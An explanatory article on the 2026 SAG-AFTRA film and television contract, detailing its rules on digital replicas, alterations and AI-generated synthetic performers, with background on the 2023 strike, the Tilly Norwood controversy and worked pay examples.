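# The 2026 SAG-AFTRA agreement with film and television producers and its rules on AI

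## The union, the studios and the road to the 2026 vote

On 4 June 2026, members of SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, ratified a contract with Hollywood's major studios and streaming services. The deal won 91.42% of the votes cast, according to the union magazine article *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), though only about a fifth of eligible members voted. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 and, like its predecessors, sets minimum pay and working conditions for performers in film, scripted television and streaming.

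The agreement also contains rules on artificial intelligence. Some tighten the terms on digital copies of real performers that the union first won in 2023. Others cover AI-generated performers that are not based on a particular person. Under a test that was not in the 2023 agreement, producers agreed to use one only if it "brings significant additional value" to the film or series, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios*.

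### The two parties and their contract

SAG-AFTRA, the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, was formed in 2012 by the merger of two unions that date from the 1930s. *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (SAG-AFTRA News, 2026) reports 160,000 members, including actors, stunt performers, dancers, singers, puppeteers, voice-over artists, announcers and broadcast journalists. Some members are not covered by the film and television contract, including many employees of the public broadcaster NPR, who have a different one. The actor Sean Astin is the union's president, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland is its national executive director and chief negotiator.

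SAG-AFTRA negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which Associated Press (2026) described as the negotiator for a coalition of Hollywood's major studios, streamers and production companies. The coalition includes Netflix, Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery. The AMPTP bargains and signs on the companies' behalf, and each company, called a "Producer" in the contract, must then meet the obligations. The AMPTP also negotiates with the Writers Guild of America and the Directors Guild of America, so the three unions' talks tend to fall within the same few months.

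People in the industry call the contract "TV/Theatrical", shorthand for two agreements that the parties negotiate together: the Codified Basic Agreement, for films, and the Television Agreement. According to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), they cover motion pictures, scripted primetime dramatic television, streaming content and "new media", an industry term for work made for online release.

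At the end of each round of bargaining, the parties sign a Memorandum of Agreement, which sets out changes to the existing contract and leaves the rest in place. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), for example, amended a text that the parties had codified in 2014 and revised in 2017, 2020 and 2022. The AI rules of 2026 therefore build on those of 2023 and cannot be understood without them.

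The pay terms are minimums. SAG-AFTRA's *Constitution* (2021) bars the union from negotiating any limit on what a member may earn. Performers with enough standing can bargain for more than the minimum, but others have to rely on the contract.

### How a deal becomes binding

Under the union's constitution, the National Board, which has up to 80 members, appoints one committee to develop proposals and another to negotiate. The board must approve the proposals before they go to the employers. If the negotiators and the AMPTP agree on terms, the result is a tentative agreement, which is not yet binding. The board votes on it first. If the board approves it, the members affected by the contract vote by post, electronically or, in principle, at meetings.

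A majority of those voting can ratify the agreement, and the union's constitution sets no minimum turnout for this vote. A small share of the membership can therefore approve a binding deal.

If a majority had voted no, the negotiators would have gone back to the AMPTP, and any new deal would have needed approval from the board and then the members. Stand-In Central (2026), a website for the stand-ins who take actors' places while crews set up a shot, described this process in May and called a rejection unlikely because members usually vote yes.

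A no vote would not in itself have started a strike or immediately ended the existing contract. The board may ordinarily declare a strike only after 75% of the affected members who vote on the question support one, although it has emergency powers if an employer tries to impose a final offer or end an agreement. The 2023 agreement had an end date of 30 June 2026, but its terms were to continue after that until one side gave at least sixty days' written notice.

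### Replicas, alterations and synthetics

Film-makers were changing performers' faces and voices by computer long before the current AI tools, and the 2023 memorandum allowed producers to keep using computer-generated imagery and visual effects as they had in the past. The union and the studios had to settle which digital changes need a performer's permission, which need payment, and what happens when there is no performer. They did this by separating three things that may look alike on screen.

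A **digital replica** is a digital copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. In an example from the 2023 memorandum, an actor films a scene in the front seat of a car, and the director later wants the character in the back seat. The producer can use a replica to move the actor there.

The contract covers two kinds of digital replica. An *employment-based* digital replica is made when a performer works on a film or series and physically takes part in creating the copy, for instance by standing for a scan. The copy then portrays the performer in pictures or sound that they did not perform. An *independently created* digital replica involves no such job. For example, a studio might build a recognisable likeness of an actor from old footage and use it as a character in a film for which it never hired the actor. The distinction matters because a performer on a job already has an employer and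 a contract that can cover consent and pay, whereas a performer in old footage may not know about the new film.

Replicas can also appear on screen after the actor has died. La Nación's *Estudios de Hollywood cambiaron perspectiva frente a la IA*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) interview with Crabtree-Ireland, cited Val Kilmer, who died before an AI-generated version of him appeared in the 2026 trailer for the film *As Deep as the Grave*.

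A **digital alteration** changes a performance the actor gave, unlike a replica, which adds one that never took place. For example, an actor might play a farewell with a smile on set, and the producer might turn the smile into a scowl in editing, so that the audience sees a different performance.

A **synthetic** is an AI-generated figure that passes for a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. For example, a waiter in a café scene might have a convincing face and voice, though nobody played the part and no viewer could match the face to a real actor. The 2023 memorandum, which used the term "synthetic performer", excluded any figure voiced by a human and any role for which the producer had employed a human. Its rules covered figures made with generative AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from data and produce new content from them, but not ordinary computer-generated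 effects.

Replicas and synthetics can look much alike on screen. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap, a Hollywood trade publication, that there was "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". But a replica is based on an identifiable person, who can refuse, set conditions and ask for money. With a synthetic, Crabtree-Ireland explained to AFP, there is no particular person to ask or to pay. The contract treats the two separately because rules based on consent work only for replicas.

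### The 2023 strike and Tilly Norwood

AI became a central issue between the union and the studios in 2023. Formal talks on that year's contract opened on 7 June and ended without a deal on 12 July. The union called a strike from 14 July, which lasted 118 days, until 9 November. Pay for streaming work was a large part of the dispute, but the two sides were also stuck on AI. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* attributed the impasse to the studios' longstanding reluctance to accept contract language about a technology before there is an established practice of using it. Performers who waited for that practice to develop risked losing their jobs in the meantime.

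The settlement contained what SAG-AFTRA called its first protections around AI, and members ratified it on 5 December 2023. Broadly, producers had to get consent for many uses of digital replicas, and in some cases pay for them. To use a synthetic performer in a human role, they had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

When the parties wrote the rule on synthetic performers, hardly anyone had seen one. Two years later, in July 2025, the London production company Particle6 introduced "Tilly Norwood", a young woman generated entirely with AI, in a comedy sketch. The company's founder, the Dutch comedian and technologist Eline Van der Velden, told a British trade publication that it was discussing representation for Norwood with talent agencies, and presented Norwood as a future Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman.

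Hollywood took little notice until late September, when Van der Velden launched an AI talent studio called Xicoia at an industry event in Zurich. She said that talks with agencies had advanced and that a signing would be announced within months. Agencies find work for human actors, so if one signed Norwood, the character might compete with them for the same parts. Smith (2025) collected the reactions in *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*. The actor Emily Blunt, who was shown the news while recording a podcast, begged the agencies not to sign Norwood. Mara Wilson, a former child star, asked why nobody had hired one of the living young women whose faces had been used to create the character.

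On 30 September the union issued a statement opposing the replacement of human performers by synthetic ones. It said Norwood was a character, not an actor, and came from a program "trained on the work of countless professional performers" who had neither given permission nor been paid. The union was objecting to the use of actors' work as well as the loss of jobs, even though nobody could recognise a particular actor in Norwood. Michigan Public's *Could 'the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman' be an AI avatar?* (2025) reported Astin as saying that the existing contract required studios to notify the union and bargain over terms before using synthetic performers.

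Van der Velden replied that Norwood was "a piece of art" and not a replacement for a human being, and that audiences should judge AI characters as their own genre.

The alarm was out of proportion to what Norwood had done. In this coverage, the only evidence of the agencies' interest was Van der Velden's word. Norwood had so far appeared publicly only in short social media clips, delivering monologues to the camera, and it was unclear whether she could play a scene with another actor. Whoopi Goldberg, on the talk show *The View*, was relaxed because AI figures did not yet move like people, though she thought they might in two or three years. The veteran producer Charlie Fink expected a great many synthetic actors, but not in the most prestigious films. Background and voice actors seemed more at risk than stars.

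By July 2026 Norwood had a feature film in production, *Misaligned*, set in a digital world and with other AI-generated actors in the cast. Van der Velden said in CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* that she had turned down offers for Norwood to appear in live-action films because those parts should go to humans. She also said that her company had grown sixfold, to about 40 people. She compared fearing Norwood at an audition to fearing Elsa from the animated film *Frozen*. But a human actor voices Elsa, and audiences don't mistake a cartoon for a filmed person. The contract's rules on synthetics are aimed at figures that audiences could mistake for filmed people, and Crabtree-Ireland has named Norwood as an example.

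### The 2026 talks

The union was already preparing for the next contract by the time of the Norwood uproar. During 2025 it held meetings where members described their wages and working conditions, and Astin, who chaired the negotiating committee, tried to attend all of them. The meetings produced what the union's magazine called "a very long list of proposals".

SAG-AFTRA began negotiating with the AMPTP on 9 February 2026, the first of the three big Hollywood unions to do so that year. The two sides extended the talks in March, then paused them on 15 March so that the AMPTP could bargain with the writers. The writers ratified their own four-year deal on 24 April. The actors' talks resumed on 27 April and ended on 2 May with a tentative agreement.

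The talks were far calmer than in 2023. Crabtree-Ireland, quoted in TAG24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union agree to new AI protections*, said the studios had entered negotiations "with a different perspective" and credited the strikes with resetting the relationship. Film and television contracts normally last three years, but this one lasts four because the studios and streamers asked for an extra year in the interest of stability.

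The union kept the terms confidential until its board had seen them. The board approved the deal on 11 May and recommended a yes vote. The union then published an 18-page summary, and on 14 May it began the ballot by mailing postcards to eligible members. According to Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA National Board "Decisively" Approves Tentative Agreement* (2026), members had until 5 p.m. Pacific time on 4 June to vote. The union announced the result the same day, and the new contract took effect on 1 July.

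## The rules on digital replicas of real performers

Crabtree-Ireland described the AI terms of 2026 to TheWrap as "a lot of small pieces and mid-sized pieces" that together made a fundamental improvement.

Most of the 2026 changes on replicas close gaps in the wording of SAG-AFTRA's 2023 memorandum. This account of them relies on extracts from a summary of the tentative deal, published as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The summary is less exact than a contract and leaves some points open. Its subjects match those of the final memorandum, for which Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), an outline by a law firm that advises employers, lists revised terms on consent, payment, residuals, minors, security and transfer.

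### Consent under the 2023 rules

A producer that wants to scan a performer for an employment-based replica must give 48 hours' notice, or tell the performer at the time of hiring if the scan is sooner than that. It also needs the performer's "clear and conspicuous" consent to the scan. The consent can be part of the employment contract, but the performer has to sign or initial that passage separately.

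A producer that has made a replica still needs consent to use it in pictures or sound that the performer never recorded. The consent must include "a reasonably specific description" of the intended use, a phrase that SAG-AFTRA's memorandum does not define. Permission to use the replica "as needed" would presumably be too vague, while a description placing it on the deck of the ship during the storm scene would presumably be specific enough. An arbitrator would have to decide the cases in between.

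As an exception, the producer does not need consent for the use if the pictures or sound remain "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The same test applies to digital alterations, so the producer has to ask before turning the farewell smile into a scowl, unless the script called for a scowl. How the exception applies to replicas is less clear. It might let a producer have the replica play an unfilmed scene as scripted, but the word "remains" suggests otherwise, since footage can only remain as scripted if it already exists.

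A producer can collect all these consents at hiring, in one set of paperwork, for the film on which the performer is working. For use in a different film, or in another medium such as a video game, the performer must sign a separate document before the use but not at the time of employment, and the two sides must bargain over the price. That timing keeps a studio from making reuse in unnamed future projects a condition of getting the job. Most performers would find it hardest to refuse when they are being hired.

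The memorandum relaxes the timing of consent for projects that the producer has identified from the start as a group, such as a trilogy. When first hired, a performer can agree to replicas in all three films if the paperwork describes the use in each. Consent for a later film counts only if the performer also works on that film or has died by the time it goes into production.

A performer's consent stays valid after death unless the performer explicitly limited it. An actor who is willing to have a replica finish the current film, but does not want to appear in anything after death, therefore needs to put that limit in writing. If the performer never consented, the producer must ask whoever legally holds the performer's rights, usually an estate. If nobody can identify or find that person, the union decides.

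Independently created replicas also need a signed consent, with a reasonably specific description, before the producer can use them. The definition includes only figures playing a character, so the clause doesn't cover a digital likeness of an actor appearing as themselves, such as in a cameo at an awards ceremony.

### How the 2023 rules set pay

When a producer uses a replica for scenes in the performer's own film, it estimates how many production days the performer would have needed to do them in person. It pays the performer for those days at their daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. The payment counts as wages for all purposes, so the producer also owes pension and health contributions on it.

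The formula is meant to remove the saving on the actor's wages, though a studio can still save on sets, travel and crew. Its main weakness is that the producer estimates the number of days it must pay for. SAG-AFTRA's memorandum requires a good-faith estimate based on "objective criteria", excluding scheduling matters such as overtime, meal breaks and rest periods, but does not name the criteria. A page count or the shooting time for similar scenes could be used, but a performer who was never on set has little to check the estimate against.

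The producer owes nothing extra when a replica alters a scene the performer did in person, as in the example of the actor moved from the front seat of a car to the back. The producer also owes nothing extra for replica work that the performer's existing fee would have covered in person. Under the television contract, for example, a "major role" performer on a one-hour programme gets a fee that covers several days. If that performer works three days and the replica does the equivalent of three more, the producer owes no further payment, because the performer would have earned no more for working those extra days in person. The same applies to a series regular whose contract already covers the period.

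The third case is Schedule F, the part of the contract for film actors who receive a large flat fee for the picture. They get no extra pay for being scanned or for the use of the replica in that film. According to SAG-AFTRA's guide to the 2023 rules, they negotiate any extra pay for use elsewhere individually. Schedule F changes only the pay, so these actors have the same right to refuse as everybody else.

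A performer receives residuals for a digital replica if it stays in the finished film in a way that would have earned them for an in-person performance. If the residuals formula depends on time worked or salary, the producer adds the replica's days to the performer's own. If only the replica appears in an episode, some formulas treat the performer as having worked as a day performer.

If the producer uses the replica in a different film, the producer and the performer must agree on a payment of no less than the day performer rate, plus any residuals. If the replica goes into a medium that has its own SAG-AFTRA contract, that contract's minimums apply instead. The 2023 rules set no minimum for independently created replicas. The producer had to bargain and make pension and health contributions on the agreed sum, which could be very small.

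Time spent being scanned also counts as work time on a day when the performer is already filming. If the performer comes in only to be scanned, the producer owes a full day's pay, or half a day's pay for a four-hour session it arranged to suit the performer's schedule. The producer owes nothing more if it is already paying the performer's full daily rate for that day.

### Background actors

Background actors have a parallel set of rules, which includes the 48 hours' notice, the separately signed consent, the reasonably specific description and the provisions on death. Producers must also try to schedule scans on days when the background actor is already working.

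The main difference is in pay. A producer owes an extra nothing for using their replica as an extra in the film it hired them for. If it uses the replica in a principal role, it must pay the principal performer's minimum for the number of days the work would have taken, plus residuals. If it alters an extra's lips or face in recorded footage to make them appear to speak a line of dialogue, it must upgrade them to day performer. At the 2026 rates in AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026), that raises their pay from $231 to $1,283 a day.

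The contract protects extras from unpaid copying by limiting what producers may use replicas for. It covers background actors only up to a set number, and a producer may not use replicas in place of the people needed to reach that number. A producer also may not use a person's replica to avoid hiring that person. Above the set number, the contract restricts producers less.

These rules do not cover "tiling." SAG-AFTRA's memorandum does not define the term, but in visual effects it usually means repeating footage of a small group across the frame until it looks like a crowd. Studios had filled stadiums this way for years, and the exclusion lets them continue. If a studio turns fifty people into a crowd of fifty thousand by tiling, none of the fifty has a claim under the replica clause. The distinction between tiling and replication therefore matters a good deal to extras, but the 2023 text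 does not define it.

### Uses that never needed permission

The longest list of exceptions concerns post-production, the stage at which editors and effects artists finish a film. SAG-AFTRA's memorandum lets a producer change a performer's image or voice without asking for purposes such as:

- cosmetics, wardrobe and noise reduction
- timing, continuity, pitch and clarity
- visual and sound effects
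- a broadcaster's content standards, if the change meets a stricter standard
- an age rating, if the change wins a wider audience
- "an adjustment in dialogue or narration"

Much of this is ordinary film-making. Nobody expects an editor to ask an actor's permission before removing the hum of a refrigerator. The item about dialogue is looser, since the text doesn't specify how large an "adjustment" can be. A producer may also change dialogue or pictures to sell the film in a particular market, such as by removing talk of a plane crash for an airline. In 2023 it could also adapt a performer's lips, face and voice to a foreign language, but the 2026 agreement partly reverses that exemption.

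The consent and pay rules for replicas also exempt two customary kinds of effect. One shows a feat that no human could do without serious risk to life or health. The other shows a character viewers can't recognise, such as one in a mask. The replica rules don't cover performance capture either, in which computers track an actor's movements and expressions to animate a digital character.

The consent requirement for independently created replicas has its own exception for uses that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, would protect. The memorandum's examples are comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudrama, and historical or biographical work. A film about the life of a dead star could therefore show a recognisable digital version of a co-star without consent under this contract, if the law would protect that use. The parties did not settle how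 far that protection extends.

That exception does not cover employment-based replicas. A studio that scanned an actor for a thriller and wants to use the scan in a satire needs the actor's consent under the ordinary rule for other films. Whether a studio needs consent can therefore depend on which of the two categories a replica belongs to, and in 2023 some replicas fell into neither.

### Replicas made without a scan

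The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the performer's "physical participation" in creating it. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, described it more loosely as a replica made in connection with a job, for which a performer "might be asked" to take part in a scan.

Producers can now build a replica of an actor without a scan, because a few weeks of filming capture the actor's face from many angles and in many moods. Under the 2023 wording, a producer could have argued that such a replica was not employment-based, since the performer had done nothing to help create it. If the producer then used it in the same film, it would not have counted as independently created either, because that category requires that the performer is not employed in the role. In a different film, it would have counted as independently created, so no minimum price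 would have applied and the producer could have used the First Amendment exception.

According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 agreement treats a replica made from a film's own photography, without the performer's physical participation, as employment-based, with all the protections of that category. This applies to background actors too. The union could have argued that acting in front of the camera is physical participation, but it no longer needs to.

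This is probably the most important of the replica changes, because the older rule depended on a technique that is going out of use. But the 2023 protections of 48 hours' notice and pay for scanning time apply only when the performer provides services, and making a copy from existing footage requires none. The performer then has to rely on the rules on how the replica is used.

### Which script counts

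The exception for footage that stays "substantially as scripted" was weak because the 2023 text did not say which script. In the farewell scene, for example, the actor smiles, as written. Three months later the director decides the character should be bitter, and a writer produces new pages in which the character scowls. The producer could then change the actor's face and say that the scene is now as scripted.

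Under the 2026 agreement, "scripted" refers only to a script that the performer or background actor received on or before the last date on which they performed the scene. New pages that arrive after that date would not count, so the producer would have to ask the actor. If the producer calls the actor back to reshoot the scene and hands over the new pages first, they do count, but the actor has read them by then and can object or play the scene accordingly.

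The exception still contains the word "substantially", and the summary lists no change to the post-production exemption for adjusting dialogue. A producer that wants to alter a line after the shoot may now rely on that exemption instead. How well the new definition works will depend on whether arbitrators treat a changed meaning as an "adjustment".

### A minimum price, and an example

The 2023 rules let a producer and a performer agree on any price for an independently created replica. The 2026 agreement makes the day performer rate the minimum and requires residuals if a human would have earned them for the same performance. The Association of Talent Agents gives the example of a replica that the performer had made before the production, which suggests the parties had in mind a market where actors own digital copies of themselves and license them.

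To see what the change is worth, suppose a day performer is working on a feature film at the union minimum, and a replica plays scenes that would have taken the actor three more days. According to the AMPTP's tables, the minimum day performer rate rises from $1,246 to $1,283 on 1 July 2026.

In the actor's own film, the formula gives 3 × $1,283, or $3,849. The producer also contributes to the pension and health plans. SAGindie's *NOTICE* (2026), a guide to the new terms for low-budget film-makers, gives the contribution rate as 22% for principal performers from 6 September 2026, which adds about $847. The table compares this with the other two cases.

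| Where the replica appears | Last rate under the 2023 agreement | First rate under the 2026 agreement | Residuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actor's own film | $3,738 | $3,849 | Under both agreements |
| Another film, using the same replica | Negotiable, at least $1,246 | Negotiable, at least $1,283 | Under both agreements |
| A film with no job for the actor, using an independently created replica | Negotiable, no minimum | Negotiable, at least $1,283 | Required only under the 2026 agreement |

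If the day performer rate applies to each day of work replaced, the minimum for three days of scenes is $3,849 in every row. If it applies once per use, the minimum in the lower two rows is only $1,283. The contract multiplies the daily rate by the days replaced when the replica appears in the actor's own film. For another film, the 2023 text only makes the day performer rate "the minimum for purposes of the bargaining", and the 2026 summary describes the new minimum for independently created replicas in much the same way. The name of the rate favours a daily reading, but the wording, as far as it goes, secures only one payment.

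The gap is wider for a better-paid actor. Someone who earns $5,000 a day would get $15,000 for the three days in their own film, because that formula uses the actor's own rate. Elsewhere, the contract guarantees that actor no more than a beginner would get, and their agent has to negotiate anything above that.

The formula can also make a replica cost more than the actor would. If a producer hires a performer for one day and uses a replica for the equivalent of four more, the five days cost $6,415 at the day rate, while the minimum for a performer hired by the week is $4,456. A producer planning that much replica work would save money by hiring the performer by the week, because the weekly fee would also cover the replica's work within that week. In television, a major role performer's minimum of $11,290 on a one-hour programme covers eight days, so adding three days of replica work to three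 days in person costs the producer nothing extra.

Low-budget films have lower minimums. SAGindie lists a rate of $257 a day for the smallest films. If the reduced rates also apply to digital replicas, three days' pay would be $771.

### Dubbing into other languages

When studios sell films and series abroad, a second actor has traditionally dubbed the voice in each language. AI tools can now make the original actor seem to speak fluent Korean, for example, in the actor's own voice and with matching lip movements. The 2023 rules let producers do this without consent.

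The 2026 agreement reverses this for productions that begin principal photography, the main period of filming, on or after 1 July 2027. For these productions, the producer needs the performer's consent to use a digital replica to dub the performance into another language. Productions that start filming earlier, including during the agreement's first year, stay under the old rule no matter when they are dubbed. A series shot in the spring of 2027 could still get an AI-made German version in 2030 without the cast's consent.

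The Association of Talent Agents says the new rule covers replicas that render a performance into another language. That clearly includes a cloned voice. It is less clear whether a producer needs consent when a human actor dubs the voice and software only reshapes the original actor's lips to match. The difference could matter because the 2023 exemption listed lips, face and voice separately. The association's summary mentions no fee for dubbing, and the contract does not appear to set one, though a performer who can refuse may be able to ask for one.

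### Replicas in a strike

A strike puts pressure on studios by stopping work. A studio with good replicas of its cast might be able to keep working on a half-finished film during a strike, and the 2023 replica clause did not forbid this if the actors had consented when they were hired. This was not a realistic way to finish a film during the 2023 strike, but it may well be by the time the new contract expires in 2030.

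The 2026 agreement bars producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. As worded, the first condition depends only on whether the contract requires consent, so a consent that the actor signed months earlier would not exempt the producer. Because of the second condition, the ban does not cover performers who are still obliged to work, for instance under another SAG-AFTRA contract that the strike does not affect.

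During a strike, a producer could still use replicas in ways that need no consent, such as cleaning up sound, adding effects and adjusting continuity, much as it could in any strike by actors. The scope of the "as scripted" exception is again uncertain. If an arbitrator read it to let a replica play an unfilmed scene straight from the script, the ban would not cover the use that would hurt strikers most. The better reading is that the exception applies to footage that already exists, and the strike rule gives the union a strong reason to insist on that reading.

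### Scans, personal data and children

Under the 2026 agreement, a producer must now have an "articulable business reason" when it asks a performer or background actor to consent to a scan. The clause is aimed at productions that routinely scan everyone in case the data proves useful. A planned effects shot would count as a reason, but a general policy of scanning everyone presumably would not.

When a producer hires a performer, it has to give its reason for scanning them only if the performer asks, and the summary does not specify what kind of answer the producer must give. The rule will probably help the union more than the individual, because the union can challenge a studio's general practice and make the studio explain it before an arbitrator. The rule also applies only to scans, so fewer producers will need to give a reason as replicas made from ordinary footage become more common.

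The agreement also bars producers from using a performer's fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for any purpose unrelated to the film, except to run security equipment such as fingerprint door locks. High-resolution scans and photographs can capture these details by accident, and the details can identify a person for life. The restriction doesn't cover face shape or voice, so performers depend on the replica rules to protect those.

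The 2026 terms similarly limit audition recordings, which a producer may use only for casting. The producer may not make a recording public without the performer's written consent, obtained at the time of use. Actors now send in large numbers of "self-tapes", auditions filmed at home, and most go to companies that never hire them. The clause is among the casting rules and does not mention AI, but its wording would also bar a producer from using a self-tape to build a replica.

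Producers may not use a minor's digital replica to show the minor nude or in simulated sexual activity, even if the minor or a parent consents. In almost all the other replica rules, consent makes a difference.

Producers must also limit access to the replicas they hold, allowing it only for people with a legitimate business need, and use "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access, use or copying. That phrase is common in business contracts and sets a fairly lenient standard. A studio that took sensible precautions and still lost an actor's replica to hackers might have met its duty. The 2023 clauses on replicas included no security duty, so a performer whose data leaked would have struggled to show that the studio had broken the contract.

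### Enforcement, and what happens when a replica is sold

A performer or the union can take a breach of the replica rules to arbitration, but the 2023 text limits the remedy to money. An arbitrator who finds that a studio used a replica without permission cannot order the studio to remove it from the film. Money may be enough for an actor whose complaint is about lost wages. It is a poor remedy for an actor who would have refused at any price, because the replica stays in the film and the studio in effect buys consent afterwards for an amount the arbitrator sets.

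The 2023 clauses on replicas did not deal with a sale. A replica is a file, so a company can sell it along with a film library or lose it to creditors in a bankruptcy. The buyer might be a technology firm that has never signed a union contract. A performer could then have been left with a claim against the seller, which no longer had the replica, while the buyer had not agreed to pay them or accept any other obligation.

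Under the 2026 agreement, the original producer remains responsible for compliance after it transfers a replica unless the buyer agrees in writing to the contract's replica protections, including arbitration, and the union approves the buyer's finances. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the union has 21 days to respond to a proposed transfer and may not unreasonably withhold its approval.

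This gives a selling studio a good reason to find a solvent buyer who will sign. It works less well in a bankruptcy, because if the buyer has signed nothing and the original producer has no money left, the performer still has a claim against that producer but is unlikely to collect on it.

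## The rules on AI-generated performers who copy no one

Because there is no real performer to refuse the use of a synthetic performer or ask for money, the contract gives that job to the union. A producer that wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role has to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain with it. Since 1 July 2026, the producer also has to be able to justify the choice.

### What counts as a synthetic

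SAG-AFTRA's 2023 memorandum sets four conditions, and a figure must meet all of them:

- The producer means it to give the clear impression of a human performer, and it does, but viewers could not identify it as any real one.
- No human voices it.
- It is not a digital replica.
- The producer has not hired a human performer for the role.

The 2026 agreement keeps these conditions in substance, judging by the Association of Talent Agents' extracts from the union's summary.

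Suppose a film needs a shopkeeper with ten lines. If software generates the shopkeeper's face, body and voice, and no viewer could match them to an actor, the shopkeeper is a synthetic. But fairly small changes in how the studio makes the shopkeeper would take it outside the definition.

The studio's easiest change is to generate everything but the voice and pay an actor to record the ten lines. The shopkeeper is then not a synthetic, so the studio has nothing to report or justify. The actor gets a voice job instead of an on-camera part.

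Hiring an actor for the role has the same effect, even if the actor's face never appears. The studio could record an actor playing the shopkeeper through performance capture, which the replica rules don't cover either, and use the recording to animate a generated face. Under SAG-AFTRA's memorandum, a producer can also have a performance-capture actor play several characters on the same day for no extra pay. On this wording, one actor could play the shopkeeper, a bus driver and a nurse in a day, each with a different generated face, and none of the three would be a synthetic. If the studio instead filmed the actor conventionally and replaced the face afterwards, the rule on digital alterations would apply, and the studio would normally need the actor's consent.

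If viewers would recognise an AI-generated shopkeeper as a particular real performer, the character is a replica, and the replica rules on consent and pay apply. A recognisable voice is enough, even if the face is unfamiliar.

The 2023 rules also exclude non-human characters, on the ground that producers have customarily generated these without performers. A talking badger is clearly outside the rules, but an android that looks human is a harder case. The producer could call the character non-human, and the union could reply that film-makers have customarily hired actors to play androids. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, seems to assume that the rules apply. He told TheWrap that one reason a producer might give for using a synthetic is that the character "is itself synthetic", and a producer would not need a reason if the character were outside the rules.

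It is also unclear whether the rules protect extras. The 2023 memorandum covers replicas of extras in a separate clause, and the 2026 summary often uses "performer or background actor" when it means both, but its passage on synthetics mentions only a "natural performer". A studio could therefore argue that it may fill the background of a café scene with generated customers without telling anyone. The union could answer that a café customer is a human role, and that the producers' new commitments are about human performance in general.

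A figure that looks like a video-game character would not meet the definition, because it does not give the impression of a human performer. An arbitrator would probably judge a lifelike figure by how it looks on screen, even if the studio openly advertises it as AI. The studio might argue that the advertising prevents anyone from being fooled, but that reading would exempt Tilly Norwood, the union's standard example of a synthetic.

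The rules apply to a figure that meets the whole definition only if it takes a human role that a human would otherwise have performed. The 2023 duty to notify is narrower, since it applies when the synthetic replaces someone the producer would have hired under this contract. A producer could say that without AI it would have cut the shopkeeper from the script. The producer also makes that judgement first, when the union may know nothing about the role.

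### The 2023 duty to notify and bargain

Under the 2023 agreement, a producer using a synthetic in this way had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". Consideration means payment or something else of value, and "if any" meant that the appropriate amount might be nothing.

The duty was weak because bargaining in good faith requires a party to negotiate honestly but not to reach agreement. The memorandum set no deadline for the notice and did not expressly require it before filming. A producer could notify the union, meet with it and listen, then go ahead without offering anything. The union could complain to an arbitrator about a missing notice or sham talks, but it had no standard for arguing that the producer should have hired a human.

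The same clause requires each producer to meet with the union at least twice a year, if the union asks, to discuss how the producer uses and plans to use generative AI. The union must accept confidentiality agreements for these meetings. The meetings may be the union's best chance of hearing about a synthetic that a producer has not reported.

### What the 2026 agreement adds

Producers now agree to "a principle strongly favoring human performances". They also agree that human performers will continue to do the work the contract covers, though TheWrap's account of this commitment includes the word "overwhelmingly", which would leave room for exceptions. A principle this general will rarely decide a dispute by itself, but it might lead an arbitrator to side with the union where the more specific terms are unclear.

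The main specific term is the test of "significant additional value", though the parties did not agree on a definition, according to TheWrap's sources. The synthetic has to bring that value "to the motion picture", so only saving the studio money should not count. A producer might reply that the money saved by using a synthetic as a shopkeeper pays for a better car chase. The union would presumably answer that this argument would justify replacing any performer.

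The value must also go beyond what the film could have had without the synthetic performer. According to the Association of Talent Agents, digital replication may count as human performance for this purpose, so the producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds significant value compared with a digital replica as well as with a live actor.

Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that when a producer cites safety as a reason to use a synthetic performer, the union will ask why a replica of a member would not do. If a shopkeeper has to fall through a burning floor, for example, the producer has a good case against using a live actor, and perhaps even a stunt performer, but almost none against using a replica, which can do the fall just as convincingly. Astin described the same order of preference in the Los Angeles Times' *AI protections and a merged pension plan*, saying that producers should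 look first to replicas and bargain over synthetics only for "some very unique use".

That removes most technical reasons for using a synthetic performer. A director who wants a face that no viewer has seen before can cast an unknown actor.

The comparison does encourage producers to use replicas, which can also reduce the time actors spend on set. In the burning floor example, the actor would not be paid for the replica's fall, because the 2023 rules on consent and pay exempt feats that would put a human in serious danger. The actor would benefit from being hired to play the shopkeeper.

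Producers have also committed to "a strict notice and bargaining schedule", according to the summary, which doesn't give the number of days. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take roughly a month, possibly including arbitration. That is a long time for a part that an actor could film in a day. But fixed deadlines could help producers, since under the 2023 rules neither side knew when the talks had to end.

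### A ban or a statement of intent

News reports have often described the new test as a ban with an exception. TheWrap wrote that a studio will not use an AI performer in a role that a union performer could fill unless the AI performer brings the required value. RedShark News and *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026), conference notes from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, both said that studios must demonstrate this value before using the AI performer.

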